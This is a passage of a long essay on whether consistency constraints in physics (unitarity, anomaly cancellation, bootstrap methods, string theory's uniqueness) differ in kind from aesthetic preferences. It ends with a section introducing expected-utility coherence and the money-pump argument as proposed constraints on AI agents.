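where the prime marks the momentum after the collision. Either the collision changes nothing or *f*A equals *f*B. All particles that interact with one another must therefore couple to gravitons with the same strength.

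The momentum here includes energy as its fourth component, so gravitons couple to all forms of energy. Weinberg found that a particle of mass *m* and energy *E* responds to a body at rest as if it had a gravitational mass of *f*(2*E* − *m*²/*E*). With *f* equal to 1, this is *m* for a slow particle and 2*E* for light. The factor of 2 is why starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as in a Newtonian calculation.

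The same reasoning applies to massless particles of any whole-number spin, as Bekaert, Boulanger and Sundell (2010), in *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier*, set out:

| Spin of the massless particle | Quantity that must be conserved | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of the couplings | electric charge is conserved |
| 2 | sum of coupling × momentum | all the couplings are equal |
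| 3 | sum of coupling × momentum × momentum | all the couplings are zero |

To check the last case, suppose that two identical particles collide head-on, each with momentum *p*, and leave at an angle θ to their original line. Along that line, the conserved quantity is 2*gp*² before the collision and 2*gp*² cos²θ afterwards, where *g* is the coupling. These are equal only if the particles continue straight on or bounce straight back, or if *g* is zero. Therefore, no massless particle with a spin of 3 or more can produce a long-range force.

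Bekaert and colleagues add that a massless spin-2 particle that interacts with itself must obey Einstein's equations at low energies, so a physicist who accepts relativity and finds such a particle has essentially no choice about its low-energy theory.

The premises still exclude many possibilities. Weinberg did not try to explain why massless particles of spin 1 and 2 exist. His argument also requires special relativity to hold exactly, but some theorists think that gravity emerges from a deeper system, and special relativity might not hold exactly in that system. *Challenges for Emergent Gravity* identifies no other reason to expect gravity to act equally on everything in models where matter emerges from the same ingredients.

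Bekaert and colleagues describe two further limits of the argument. It restricts only couplings that remain at low energy, so massless particles of higher spin could still interact in ways that vanish at low energy. It also assumes that spacetime is flat. In a curved spacetime with a cosmological constant (an energy of empty space), Mikhail Vasiliev found classical equations for interacting massless fields of spin 2, 4, 6 and so on without end. Theorists had long suspected that such theories were impossible.

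### Chew's bootstrap

Weinberg began his 1964 paper by admitting that field theory might not survive in particle physics. The strong force was too strong for a series of Feynman diagrams to be useful, and experimenters kept finding new strongly interacting particles, called hadrons. Many theorists hoped to work directly with the S-matrix, which lists the amplitudes for all possible collisions.

Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, thought that consistency would determine the S-matrix completely. In his view, no hadron was elementary. Each was made of other hadrons, held together by the exchange of still others, and only one set of particles could be consistent with itself in this way. He called the idea the bootstrap.

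The ρ meson gives the simplest example. Two pions can attract each other by exchanging a ρ. If the attraction is strong enough, the pions briefly form a combination with the same spin as the ρ, and Chew took this combination to be the ρ itself. The calculated mass and coupling must then equal the values assumed at the start, which gives two equations for two unknowns and leaves nothing to adjust. Theorists obtained a particle resembling the ρ, but its calculated properties matched experiment poorly, and nobody could solve the equations for all the hadrons together.

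David Gross, who was Chew's doctoral student, remembered the programme as "a great adventure to find a unique theory of hadrons". He helped to end it in 1973, when he and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, showed that in gauge theories such as one based on SU(3), the force becomes weak at short distances. This explained why high-energy electrons seemed to bounce off small, nearly free objects inside the proton. The resulting theory, quantum chromodynamics, replaced the bootstrap. Hadrons are composite, as Chew believed, but they consist of quarks and gluons.

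Chew's principles were correct but too weak to single out one theory. Quantum chromodynamics obeys unitarity, relativity and causality, but a version with five colours or a heavier strange quark would obey them too and would have different hadrons. The bootstrap conditions therefore have many solutions, and experiment had to select one. In 1998 Weinberg considered quantum chromodynamics established, although nobody could yet calculate the proton's mass from it. Lattice calculations have since given that mass to within a few per cent.

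### From five string theories to 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions

String theory grew out of the bootstrap. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano was looking for an amplitude that would describe both the hadrons that form in a collision and those that the colliding particles exchange. He proposed

$$A(s,t)=\frac{\Gamma(-\alpha(s))\,\Gamma(-\alpha(t))}{\Gamma(-\alpha(s)-\alpha(t))},\qquad \alpha(s)=\alpha_0+\alpha' s$$

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions and is infinite at zero and at every negative whole number. The amplitude therefore becomes infinite whenever α(*s*) is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each of these values corresponds to one or more particles with a definite mass. Physicists soon recognized this endless series of particles as the vibrations of a string.

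Closed strings also produced a massless particle of spin 2, which was unwelcome because no such hadron exists. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, and independently Tamiaki Yoneya, suggested that the particle was the graviton. Weinberg had argued that such a particle has to act like gravity if it interacts at low energies at all, which made their suggestion plausible.

By 1985 theorists knew of five consistent superstring theories. Three of them contain gauge groups, the ones that Green and Schwarz's anomaly calculation allows. Gross was excited by how little freedom remained, and thought a unified string theory might let physicists calculate all the fundamental constants, and perhaps even the number of dimensions of space. In the 1990s theorists found mathematical relations called dualities, which suggest that the five theories are different limits of a single one.

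However, a unique theory can have many solutions. The shape in which the six extra dimensions curl up determines which particles and forces appear at low energies. A typical shape can have several hundred holes of various dimensions, and fields similar to magnetic fields can thread each hole with a whole number of units. Five hundred holes with ten possible values each give 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. In 2003 Shamit Kachru and three co-authors described how to make some of these solutions long-lived, with a small positive energy in empty space like that of the observed universe. Other physicists still dispute whether such solutions exist.

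Even many measurements would not pick out one solution from such a large set. If experimenters measured the constants of the Standard Model to a hundred digits in total, and the solutions were spread evenly over the possible values, about 10⁴⁰⁰ solutions would still fit the data.

Some string theorists responded by giving up the expectation that the theory would be unique. Susskind wrote that, judged by uniqueness and elegance, string theory had gone "from being the beauty to the beast", and he argued that uniqueness had been a matter of taste. He proposed explaining the small energy of empty space by selection, as some physicists do for the Higgs mass. Weinberg called this approach a retreat from the hope of calculating every constant, but thought that physicists might have to accept it. Gross refused to accept it, quoting Churchill's "never give up". At a string theory conference in 2005,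 the moderator asked whether fundamental physics or selection would eventually explain the energy of empty space. The panel split evenly, but by one estimate the audience voted against selection by about four to one.

Susskind was right that uniqueness is not a consistency constraint. Newton's equations allow infinitely many planetary systems, and nobody considers this a flaw. But string theory's large number of solutions undermines Gross's 1985 argument, because if physicists have to find the right solution by experiment, they cannot derive the constants from consistency alone.

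### Whether consistency is enough

In a 2010 lecture, the string theorist Andrew Strominger graded string theory on a report card. He expected physicists to agree about the individual grades but not about whether the theory passed overall. Lubos Motl, a defender of string theory, and Peter Woit, a critic, both agreed with the grades and drew opposite conclusions. Ritson finds the same pattern in much of the controversy. Both sides wanted a theory of quantum gravity to be free of contradiction and to agree with quantum mechanics and general relativity, but they disagreed about how much meeting these requirements proves.

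Schwarz made the strongest claim, writing in 1998 that string theorists had found "the unique mathematical structure" that consistently combines quantum mechanics and general relativity, and that it was therefore almost certainly correct. The string theorist Brian Greene hoped for a theory showing that "things are the way they are because they have to be that way". Susskind argued more modestly that physicists can learn what is possible from one consistent structure containing both gravity and quantum mechanics, even if it does not describe this universe.

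Carlo Rovelli, who helped develop loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, considers consistency necessary but not sufficient. He also requires a theory to be complete, simple and in full agreement with known low-energy physics, and he would ultimately judge it by experience. The philosopher Dean Rickles points out that several approaches to quantum gravity seem to satisfy the same requirements. Feynman did not consider the absence of infinities a sufficient reason to believe that string theory is unique.

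Schwarz's argument requires string theory to be consistent and every alternative to fail. Nobody has shown that every alternative fails. There is considerable support for string theory's consistency but no complete proof, because physicists generally know the theory only as a series of approximations. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that string theory in certain curved spacetimes is equivalent to an ordinary quantum field theory with one fewer dimension, which would give string theory an exact definition there. Lee Smolin, a critic of string theory, has objected that this equivalence is only a conjecture. Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, replied that physicists normally rely on calculation and cross-checks, and can understand much more than they can prove.

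The two sides also disagreed about a calculation of black hole entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a black hole can have. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted these states for a special kind of five-dimensional black hole and got the same answer that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived by other means. This agreement is good evidence that string theory is consistent, since the two calculations could have disagreed. But as Rovelli argued, it does not favour string theory over loop quantum gravity, which can also claim partial success with black hole entropy. The agreement would be much stronger evidence for Schwarz's view if the rival theories had failed the same test.

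### The modern bootstrap

Theorists have since revived Chew's method for more limited problems, with much better results. The best example is the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnets that each point up or down. At one critical temperature, the pattern of up and down magnets looks statistically the same at any magnification. The correlation between two magnets a distance *r* apart then falls as 1/*r*^(2Δσ), where Δσ is called a scaling dimension. A second scaling dimension, Δε, plays the same role for the local energy.

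To calculate these numbers, theorists consider the correlation among four magnets. They can group the magnets into pairs in different ways, and every grouping must give the same result. This leads to an equation of the form

$$\sum_O \lambda_O^2\,F_O(u,v)=0$$

where *O* runs over the quantities that can appear when two magnets are close together. Each *F* is a function that the scaling dimensions determine, *u* and *v* describe the positions, and the squares λ² cannot be negative. A theorist proposes a set of scaling dimensions and asks a computer to find a weighted combination of the equation's values and derivatives that makes the contribution of every *F* positive. If there is one, the sum cannot be zero, so the proposal is impossible.

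By themselves, these conditions leave a large range of possibilities. Theorists add two assumptions: the system looks the same when all the magnets flip, and an experimenter has to adjust only two quantities, temperature and magnetic field, to reach the critical point. Only a tiny region then remains, near Δσ = 0.5181488 and Δε = 1.412625. Computer simulations of the magnets agree with these values but are less precise. The same values describe a fluid at the critical point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Consistency thus determines the Ising model's numbers to about seven digits, but only after physicists have specified a few facts about the system.

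For effective theories, consistency gives limits instead of values. One is the 2006 result of Adams, Arkani-Hamed and their co-authors that *c* must be positive in the amplitude *cs*²/Λ⁴, which applies here to particles that scatter straight ahead. The derivation starts from causality. If signals cannot travel faster than light, the amplitude is a smooth function of complex energies except at particular places on the real axis. If it also grows more slowly than *s*² at high energies, one can express *c* through the total cross section σ for the particles to collide:

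$$\frac{c}{\Lambda^4}=\frac{2}{\pi}\int\frac{\sigma(s)}{s^2}\,ds$$

The right-hand side is positive because a cross section cannot be negative. If *c* were negative, signals could travel faster than light through a region where the field is already changing. Later results also limit how large some constants can be relative to others.

Gravity complicates this limit because the exchange of a massless graviton makes the forward amplitude infinite, so a slightly negative *c* may be acceptable. *Asymptotic safety, quantum gravity, and the swampland* (Basile, Knorr and colleagues, 2026) mentions possible violations of this size in asymptotically safe gravity. If confirmed, the violations could mean that asymptotic safety only approximates a different theory, such as string theory.

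Theorists have also tried to derive Veneziano's amplitude and its relatives without assuming that strings exist. When two particles scatter into two, unitarity and causality are not enough to single out these amplitudes, because theorists have constructed alternatives with adjustable masses that pass the usual tests. In 2024, Arkani-Hamed, Clifford Cheung and two co-authors published a study of collisions involving more particles, where an amplitude must split correctly into simpler amplitudes whenever an intermediate particle becomes real. This requirement excluded the simplest alternatives but not the string amplitudes.

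In 2025 Cheung, Grant Remmen and their collaborators derived string amplitudes by further assuming that the amplitude falls extremely fast at high energies and equals zero at no more places than necessary. These assumptions do not involve strings, but consistency does not require them. Amplitudes in quantum electrodynamics fall much more slowly, and nobody considers them inconsistent for that reason. The derivations also leave out loops and do not determine how the extra dimensions curl up.

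Models with many dimensions and supersymmetry provide evidence that gravity itself restricts which theories are possible. Basile and colleagues report that whenever physicists have been able to classify a family of these theories and settle which are consistent, the consistent ones seem to correspond exactly to solutions of string theory. They also point out that string theory appears to have a finite or at least countable number of solutions, however large, while an ordinary quantum field theory has constants that can vary continuously. In this sense, string theory is much more rigid than the Standard Model.

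Physicists do not know whether every consistent theory of quantum gravity is a string theory. The proposed conditions that would exclude the most theories are generally the least well established. Asymptotic safety may conflict with the usual account of black hole entropy, but Basile and colleagues list ways it could avoid the conflict, for example by including infinitely many fields. They also accept that two different theories of quantum gravity could lead to the same low-energy physics. In that case, physicists could not identify the underlying theory even from a complete list of consistent low-energy theories.

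## Whether consistency constraints differ in kind from aesthetic preferences

Consistency arguments rule out some theories, although even the strongest leave more than one possible. Appeals to elegance do not seem able to rule out any. If that is right, it is a mistake to treat consistency as just another virtue of a theory, like simplicity or symmetry.

### The argument for a difference in kind

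The argument has three premises:

1. A theory that violates a consistency constraint loses its predictions, or contradicts a well-tested principle that it assumes.
2. Physicists can prove such a violation to someone who dislikes the result.
3. A theory that lacks beauty can keep all its predictions and contradict nothing, and nobody can prove that it is ugly to someone who likes it.

If all three are true, consistency can eliminate a theory whatever the judge's taste, and beauty cannot.

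Weinberg once gave up a theory of his own, which he had every reason to want to keep, after it was shown to conflict with special relativity. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the sum of two solutions is also a solution. He constructed a slightly nonlinear alternative in which this was no longer exactly true. Experiments found no sign of the nonlinear effects, but this did not trouble him much because the effects might have been too small to detect. Fu, in *Beauty Leads to Truth* (2025), recounts that Weinberg was troubled instead because an experimenter could use the nonlinearity to send signals instantaneously over large distances, which special relativity forbids.

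Hossenfelder uses history to argue that consistency constraints differ in kind from aesthetic preferences. In the essay that Erraticus reprinted, she argues that the great breakthroughs resolved mathematical contradictions. Einstein gave up absolute time because it contradicted Maxwell's electromagnetism, and Dirac removed a conflict between quantum mechanics and special relativity. Beauty, she argues, has led physicists both to accept wrong ideas and to reject correct ones. Kepler's nesting of planetary orbits in regular solids was beautiful but wrong, as was the idea that atoms are knots in the aether. Kepler's contemporaries thought his elliptical orbits were too ugly to be true. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of her book, agrees that history strongly influences which general theories physicists find beautiful. Dijkstra argues that aesthetic arguments fail as a guide because of this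 subjectivity.

Wells distinguishes consistency from other criteria by what physicists are prepared to give up. They can argue over falsifiability, they cannot agree on what simplicity means, and they dispute the importance of naturalness. But a theory definitively shown to be inconsistent "does not live another day", except perhaps as a convenient approximation. He therefore wants physicists to put agreement with data and mathematical consistency above their other criteria, and to check a theory for contradictions before trying to make it simpler or more natural. These checks also cost far less than a collider. Wells reports that physicists ruled out some models with extra dimensions because the models were inconsistent, without any new data.

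Wells asks which theories to keep, and the three premises directly support his answer. Hossenfelder also asks which problems to work on. Her answer to that question further assumes that working on contradictions tends to produce better theories, and one can doubt this while agreeing with Wells.

### Inconsistent theories that worked

The premise that a violation costs a theory its predictions faces an obvious counterexample in Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the electron as a small planet, held in a circular orbit by electrical attraction, and allowed only orbits whose angular momentum is a whole number *n*. In particle physicists' usual units, his assumptions and their consequence are

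$$\frac{m_ev^2}{r}=\frac{\alpha}{r^2},\qquad m_evr=n,\qquad E_n=-\frac{\alpha^2m_e}{2n^2}\approx-\frac{13.6\ \text{eV}}{n^2}$$

In Bohr's model of hydrogen, an electron that drops from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 eV as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which matches the light hydrogen emits. But the classical physics Bohr used for the orbit also implies that a circling electron radiates constantly and spirals into the nucleus in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Bohr assumed, without deriving it, that an electron in an allowed orbit does not radiate.

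Following the philosopher John Norton, Fu lists Planck's theory of the radiation from hot bodies and Newtonian cosmology as further examples alongside Bohr's atom. In Newtonian cosmology, the trouble arises when a physicist assumes that matter fills infinite space evenly and adds up its pull on a galaxy in spherical shells around some chosen point. The total is a pull towards that point, proportional to its distance, so choosing a different point gives a different pull on the same galaxy. Yet the acceleration of one galaxy relative to another is the same for every choice, and physicists can use it to derive a correct equation for the expansion of the universe.

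In ordinary logic, a single contradiction should have ruined these theories. Suppose a theory implies both that an electron radiates and that it does not. From "it radiates" one can infer "it radiates or ravens are white". Since it also does not radiate, ravens must be white, and one can derive any other statement the same way. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Heisenberg recalled that he and his colleagues liked to quote the mathematician David Hilbert on this.

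Physicists did not derive arbitrary conclusions from Bohr's inconsistent theory of the atom, and philosophers disagree about why. Bryson Brown argues that physicists had rules for which principle to use where, so they never used the conflicting claims together. Newton da Costa and Steven French reply that the claims cannot be separated so neatly, because Bohr's electron does not radiate in its orbit, which contradicts the classical physics used to describe that same orbit. Fu agrees with da Costa and French, and adds that Planck's derivation used no such separation.

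On either account, physicists avoided certain inferences, so the premise should be qualified to say that a contradiction leaves a theory without usable predictions unless its users know which inferences to avoid. With Bohr's theory, physicists had to learn this case by case, and when they tried to extend the rules to helium, they got the wrong energies. The limits are easier to identify in effective field theories. Fermi's theory of beta decay also fails if it is applied at all energies, but its own formula gives the energy at which the trouble starts, so a physicist working at 10 GeV knows that the predictions are safe. In other cases no restriction helps. For example, a theory in which the photon is exactly massless and has an uncancelled gauge anomaly does not work at any energy.

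### Can an inconsistent theory be true?

Fu asks a stricter question, whether physicists are justified in believing that inconsistent theories cannot be true. He considers four justifications and rejects three.

The justification from logic relies on explosion, the principle that every statement follows from a contradiction, but paraconsistent logics reject this principle. Fu also finds the argument circular. Explosion holds in ordinary logic because no possible situation makes a statement and its negation both true, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

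Nobody has ever observed a contradiction in nature, but this does not rule out inconsistent theories, because such a theory, like Bohr's, need not predict contradictory observations. Fu also thinks that contradiction belongs to descriptions and not to phenomena, so the lack of observed contradictions may only reflect how people choose to describe what they see. Some philosophers have deliberately used contradictory statements to describe quantum superpositions.

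Another justification is that there is a consistent final theory, and any inconsistent theory would have to conflict with it. Fu sees no independent reason to expect the final theory to be consistent. Weinberg hoped for a theory so rigid that any change would make it absurd, but this does not provide such a reason, because it assumes that an absurd theory is false.

The remaining argument, which Fu accepts, is an induction from history. Inconsistent theories, such as Bohr's, have been less successful than their consistent successors, such as quantum mechanics, so one can expect the pattern to continue.

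This induction is weaker than it looks, because successors usually do better than their predecessors, whether or not the predecessor was inconsistent. General relativity improved on Newton's theory of gravity, which was free of contradiction when applied to the solar system. Comparing rivals of the same date would be fairer, and Bohr's theory then counts against the induction. The alternative in 1913 was to apply classical physics without exceptions, which predicted that every atom would collapse.

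The argument for a difference in kind does not depend on this induction, because it requires only that a violation ruins a theory's predictions or conflicts with a tested principle. Physicists can establish both without a general theorem about truth. A probability of 1.3 is useless for predicting how many particles a detector will count. Weinberg's theory allowed signals to travel faster than light, which conflicts with special relativity. The argument still assumes that a detector does not both register a signal and fail to register it, and Fu would ask what justifies that. But every measurement relies on this assumption, including measurements that test whether one theory is more successful than another, so his induction relies on it too.

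### Consistency as an aesthetic property

Fu claims, more ambitiously, that consistency is itself an aesthetic property, so "beauty leads to truth" is right when read as "ugliness leads to falsehood". One of his examples is Dirac's complaint that quantum electrodynamics was ugly, which Fu interprets as a complaint about a suspected contradiction.

He separates a theory's framework from the empirical claims that depend on it. In Newton's physics, the laws of motion are the framework, because the law of gravitation has no testable meaning without them. Theories then fall on a scale:

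- A theory is inconsistent if its empirical claims contradict its framework.
- It is merely consistent if the claims are compatible with the framework but independent of it. Newton's law of gravitation is an example, because one could change the exponent without contradicting the laws of motion.
- It is overly consistent if the claims follow from the framework, so that even a slight change produces a contradiction. This is Fu's account of what Weinberg called rigidity.

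Fu also puts unnatural theories on this scale. On his account, the less probable the near-perfect cancellation behind the Higgs mass is, the lower the Standard Model's degree of consistency.

Fu's scale brings together several things that physicists call beautiful. But an inconsistent theory has something wrong with it, while a merely consistent one only has alternatives. Fu says he does not claim that overly consistent theories are more likely to be true than merely consistent ones, so by his own account only inconsistency rules anything out. In his treatment of naturalness, he also assumes that all the values the framework permits for the bare mass and the quantum corrections are equally likely, which consistency does not imply.

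Fu anticipates a similar complaint, which he calls the "job objection", that consistency does a purely logical job and inconsistent theories would fail even if nobody found them ugly. In response, he conjectures that scientists neither feel displeasure at a theory whose framework is inconsistent by design nor immediately judge it false. If so, they are bothered by other inconsistent theories because framework and content don't match, which he regards as a failure of harmony and therefore aesthetic.

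One of his examples is Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at a single point but encloses an area of one. No ordinary function can do this, yet physicists used the delta function and did not reject Dirac's version of quantum mechanics. The example does not support Fu very well. John von Neumann objected to such "improper" functions and rebuilt the theory without them, and mathematicians later gave the delta function a consistent definition. Physicists may have tolerated it because they had reliable rules for using it and expected that someone could repair the mathematics.

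In *The aesthetics of theory selection and the logics of art*, O'Loughlin and McCallum compare science with art. They think philosophers have concentrated too much on simplicity and symmetry, which art critics seldom treat as central. In a study they cite, mathematicians chose adjectives to describe proofs, and "simple" was unrelated to the words that expressed aesthetic approval. O'Loughlin and McCallum think science and art are more alike in valuing internal consistency, coherence and fertility. On their view, a good artwork and a new scientific theory each offer a self-contained way of seeing that people can enter and explore. They add that an artwork or a theory can have all these qualities without being any closer to the truth.

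O'Loughlin and McCallum are right that consistency does not make a theory true, as minimal SU(5) showed. But a consistency constraint is used to rule out inconsistent theories, and they allow that closeness to the truth may entail internal consistency. If it does, an inconsistent theory cannot be wholly true. Art has no comparable rule. Readers still enjoy the Sherlock Holmes stories, even though Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in the next.

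Physicists do take pleasure in consistency. Branahl calls this pleasure an "epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect of its own, because the need for internal consistency has already settled the theory's value. His argument is convincing for finished theories. The Standard Model's anomaly sums come to zero even if one finds its hypercharges hideous. But Branahl goes too far when he suggests that inevitability, unlike the other aesthetic criteria, might be sufficient for a good theory. Proton decay was inevitable in minimal SU(5) once one had chosen the group, but the prediction was wrong.

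His point also applies only to evaluating finished theories. Before a theory is finished, a physicist's pleasure in an idea can affect what he or she works on, and therefore which contradictions anyone discovers.

### Choosing which contradiction to work on

Hossenfelder's history of breakthroughs has a selection problem, because historians remember the contradictions that led to breakthroughs. For decades physicists worried that the electric field around a point-like electron contains infinite energy. In 1934 Max Born and Leopold Infeld changed Maxwell's equations to make the energy finite, and in the 1940s John Wheeler and Feynman tried to do without the field. The problem was real, but neither proposal replaced Maxwell's theory. Lev Landau took the pole he had found in quantum electrodynamics as a sign that physicists should stop using field theory to describe the strong force, but the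 successful theory of that force is a field theory.

An apparent inconsistency can also disappear. Wells mentions that gauge theories with massive force carriers looked inconsistent for years, until physicists understood the Higgs mechanism. If they had treated the inconsistency as final, they would have discarded the idea behind the Standard Model. Nobody can say how often work on such contradictions succeeds without a list of all the ones physicists have worked on. Hossenfelder's list of beautiful failures is also incomplete, because it omits the beautiful ideas that worked.

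Crowther's successful cases are also less clear-cut than she suggests. She attributes special relativity to asymmetries in Maxwell's theory that did not seem to accord with nature. Einstein began his 1905 paper with a magnet and a coil of wire. The current in the wire is the same whichever of the two is moving, but physicists gave one explanation if the magnet moved and a different one if the coil did. Both explanations predicted the same current, so there was no contradiction, and one could fairly call Einstein's complaint aesthetic. As Crowther points out, quantum mechanics began with experimental results that existing theories could not explain. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) raises the question of whether physicists could have reached general relativity and quantum field theory through consistency, elegance and uniqueness alone. They almost certainly could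 not have reached the Standard Model that way, since consistency does not fix its gauge group or its number of generations.

A proof that three principles cannot all be true still leaves a choice of which one to give up. In her blog post *good problems in foundations of physics* (2019), Hossenfelder counts dark matter as a good problem because it is an inconsistency between theory and experiment. The inconsistency alone does not determine whether to look for a new particle or a new law of gravity. Weinberg's choice between special relativity and his nonlinear theory was easy, because special relativity had passed a great many tests and his theory had passed none.

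Choosing between principles is much harder near black holes. According to one argument, if an evaporating black hole respects unitarity, anyone falling in would hit a wall of energetic particles at its edge, but the equivalence principle implies that they would notice nothing unusual there. In *Defining a crisis*, Crowther compares such principles to gladiators, each with its own supporters in the crowd. Taste may influence which principle a physicist supports, though it does not affect the calculation.

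Judgement, including aesthetic judgement, influences which conflicts physicists study and how they try to repair them. Consistency constraints could still differ in kind from aesthetic preferences, because physicists can prove that a conflict exists even when they disagree about how to repair it.

### Constraints and desiderata

Crowther distinguishes the roles a principle can play in the search for a theory. A constraint is a condition for accepting the theory. Physicists should reject a theory that violates it, unless there is strong evidence for the theory or someone shows that the principle fails in the relevant conditions. A desideratum is a feature that would be nice to have. It can suggest ideas and increase confidence in a theory that has it, but a theory without it may be perfectly acceptable. In the search for quantum gravity, Crowther classes consistency as a constraint and unification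 as a desideratum. She says that explaining gravity's weakness, one form of the hierarchy problem, is "arguably" a desideratum too.

A desideratum can help physicists find a theory even if the finished theory does not satisfy it. Ernst Mach's idea that a body's inertia comes from the other matter in the universe helped Einstein find general relativity, but Crowther cites it as a guide that a completed theory need not retain. She also uses the term "fallible constraint" for a feature that physicists hope for and count in a theory's favour when they find it, but do not require.

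Physicists can treat almost anything as a constraint, so Crowther asks for well-motivated, independent reasons before they do. She thinks a principle's success in earlier theories is not enough, especially if the new theory covers untested conditions. In 1904 Henri Poincaré listed six general principles of physics, among them the conservation of mass, and noted that recent experiments seemed to threaten all but one. The conservation of mass had been extremely successful, but relativity replaced it. Poincaré also observed that physicists can always protect a principle by adding special assumptions, but that the principle then stops being useful.

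Crowther's terms describe how physicists use a requirement, but not whether that use is justified. A research group can adopt a constraint simply because its members like it.

### Five questions to ask of a requirement

The physics suggests a test for whether a requirement is binding. It consists of five questions:

1. **Is the violation provable?** Someone who dislikes the conclusion should be able to check the derivation and find that it holds.
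2. **What does the theory lose if the violation stands?** Losing all predictions is worse than losing predictions at energies nobody can reach, and some violations cost nothing but a hoped-for explanation.
3. **Do the premises have independent support?** The evidence for them should not consist of the requirement's own appeal, or of the facts it was meant to explain.
4. **Which escapes exist?** Weinberg's nonlinear theory had one. Joseph Polchinski showed in 1991 that a restricted version avoids the instantaneous signals, but it lets different branches of the quantum wave function communicate.
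5. **How much does the requirement exclude?** A requirement can be completely secure and still leave almost everything open.

A requirement is binding for those who accept its premises if a theory can be proved to violate it and the violation takes away something the theory cannot do without. Whether others should accept the premises depends on how well supported those premises are. The remaining two questions concern how much a physicist can conclude from a binding requirement.

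| Requirement | Is the violation provable? | What is lost? | Are the premises supported? | Which escapes exist? | How much does it exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitarity | Yes, though a leading-order calculation may show only that the approximation has failed | Usable probabilities | Yes, by every test of quantum mechanics; less clearly where gravity is strong | A new particle, strong interactions or a cutoff | Weakly interacting theories of the W and Z that have no Higgs boson or substitute and claim to hold above about 1 TeV |
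| Anomaly cancellation | Yes, by adding up charges | The gauge symmetry, and with it sensible probabilities | Yes for massless force carriers such as the photon | Extra particles, or a massive force carrier and a cutoff | Most sets of charges, but few gauge groups in four dimensions |
| Renormalizability | Yes, usually by counting dimensions | Predictions near and above the cutoff | No, since they include the claim that the theory holds at all energies | Treating the theory as effective | All but a few interactions, and general relativity |
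| Naturalness | Only the size of the cancellation, once one has chosen a cutoff and a measure | No predictions, only the hope of explaining a number without knowing high-energy physics in detail | Partly; separating high and low energies has often worked, but nobody knows how probable different constants are | Accepting the cancellation, explaining it by selection or tolerating more tuning | Nothing definite, because the acceptable amount of tuning is a choice |
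| Simplicity | No, until someone chooses a measure | Nothing, except perhaps ease of testing | Weakly, because its record depends on the measure | Choosing another measure | Nothing by itself; it can break ties |

Unitarity and anomaly cancellation pass the test, simplicity fails it, and renormalizability and naturalness are in between, for different reasons.

Physicists can prove mathematically whether a theory is renormalizable, and taste plays no part in the proof. But the requirement that a theory be renormalizable depends on an optional assumption, that the theory describes nature at every energy. Before physicists accepted effective theories, the requirement looked nearly as secure as unitarity, and they relaxed it without finding any mistake in the mathematics. A requirement can therefore be entirely mathematical and still bind only people who share such an assumption. The example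 also shows a limit of the test, since physicists can answer its questions only with what they know at the time.

Naturalness also involves a calculation, but the result is a number, such as a cancellation of one part in 490, rather than a contradiction. Physicists must then judge whether that number is acceptable. Dijkstra quotes Giudice, one of the inventors of the standard measure, as describing naturalness in 2008 "in the sense of 'aesthetic beauty'". Naturalness need not be understood aesthetically, however. If someone found a well-supported distribution for the constants of nature, naturalness would become ordinary evidence against theories that make the observed values improbable, though it would still not be a consistency constraint.

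Consistency constraints and aesthetic preferences therefore differ in the kind of reason they provide. Unlike an expression of liking, a derivation of a contradiction from stated premises can persuade someone who dislikes the conclusion. The names physicists give their requirements do not reliably show which kind of reason they have. Weinberg's admiration for rigidity sounds aesthetic but partly reflects a provable fact about how few changes a theory allows, while "mathematical consistency" can refer to a preference that a theory hold at all energies.

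The answers can also change with the conditions in which physicists apply a requirement. In a particle collider, unitarity is about as secure as anything in physics. Crowther points out that in general relativity, physicists cannot state the requirement without dividing spacetime into successive moments, and the theory has no preferred way to do that. In some spacetimes, however they are divided, the state at one moment does not determine everything that follows. A physicist who rejects a theory of black holes because it violates unitarity therefore relies on a premise that nobody has tested in black holes.

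## Coherence of preferences as a proposed constraint on AI agents

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Part of the work is theoretical because researchers want to predict the behavior of agents far more capable than today's, which they can't yet experiment on. They look for properties that any capable agent must have. The best-known candidate is coherence, which means acting as if maximizing expected utility. Supporters present coherence as a constraint, much as physicists present unitarity. They argue that an agent may want anything, but it will lose things it wants if its preferences break certain rules.

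An agent here is any system that chooses actions to pursue goals, and it "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does.

### The four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If X, Y and Z have utilities of 10, 4 and 0, a fair coin flip between X and Z has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the coin flip over a guaranteed Y.

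In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this kind describes an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them for lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes and include gambles with only one possible result:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
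- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability *p* between 0 and 1, it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z. Adding the same chance of Z to both sides doesn't change the choice.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

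The agent need not calculate any utilities. Doubling all the numbers, or adding a million to each, also leaves its choices unchanged.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each improvement. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again and is three units poorer. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, so ten rounds would cost it thirty units.

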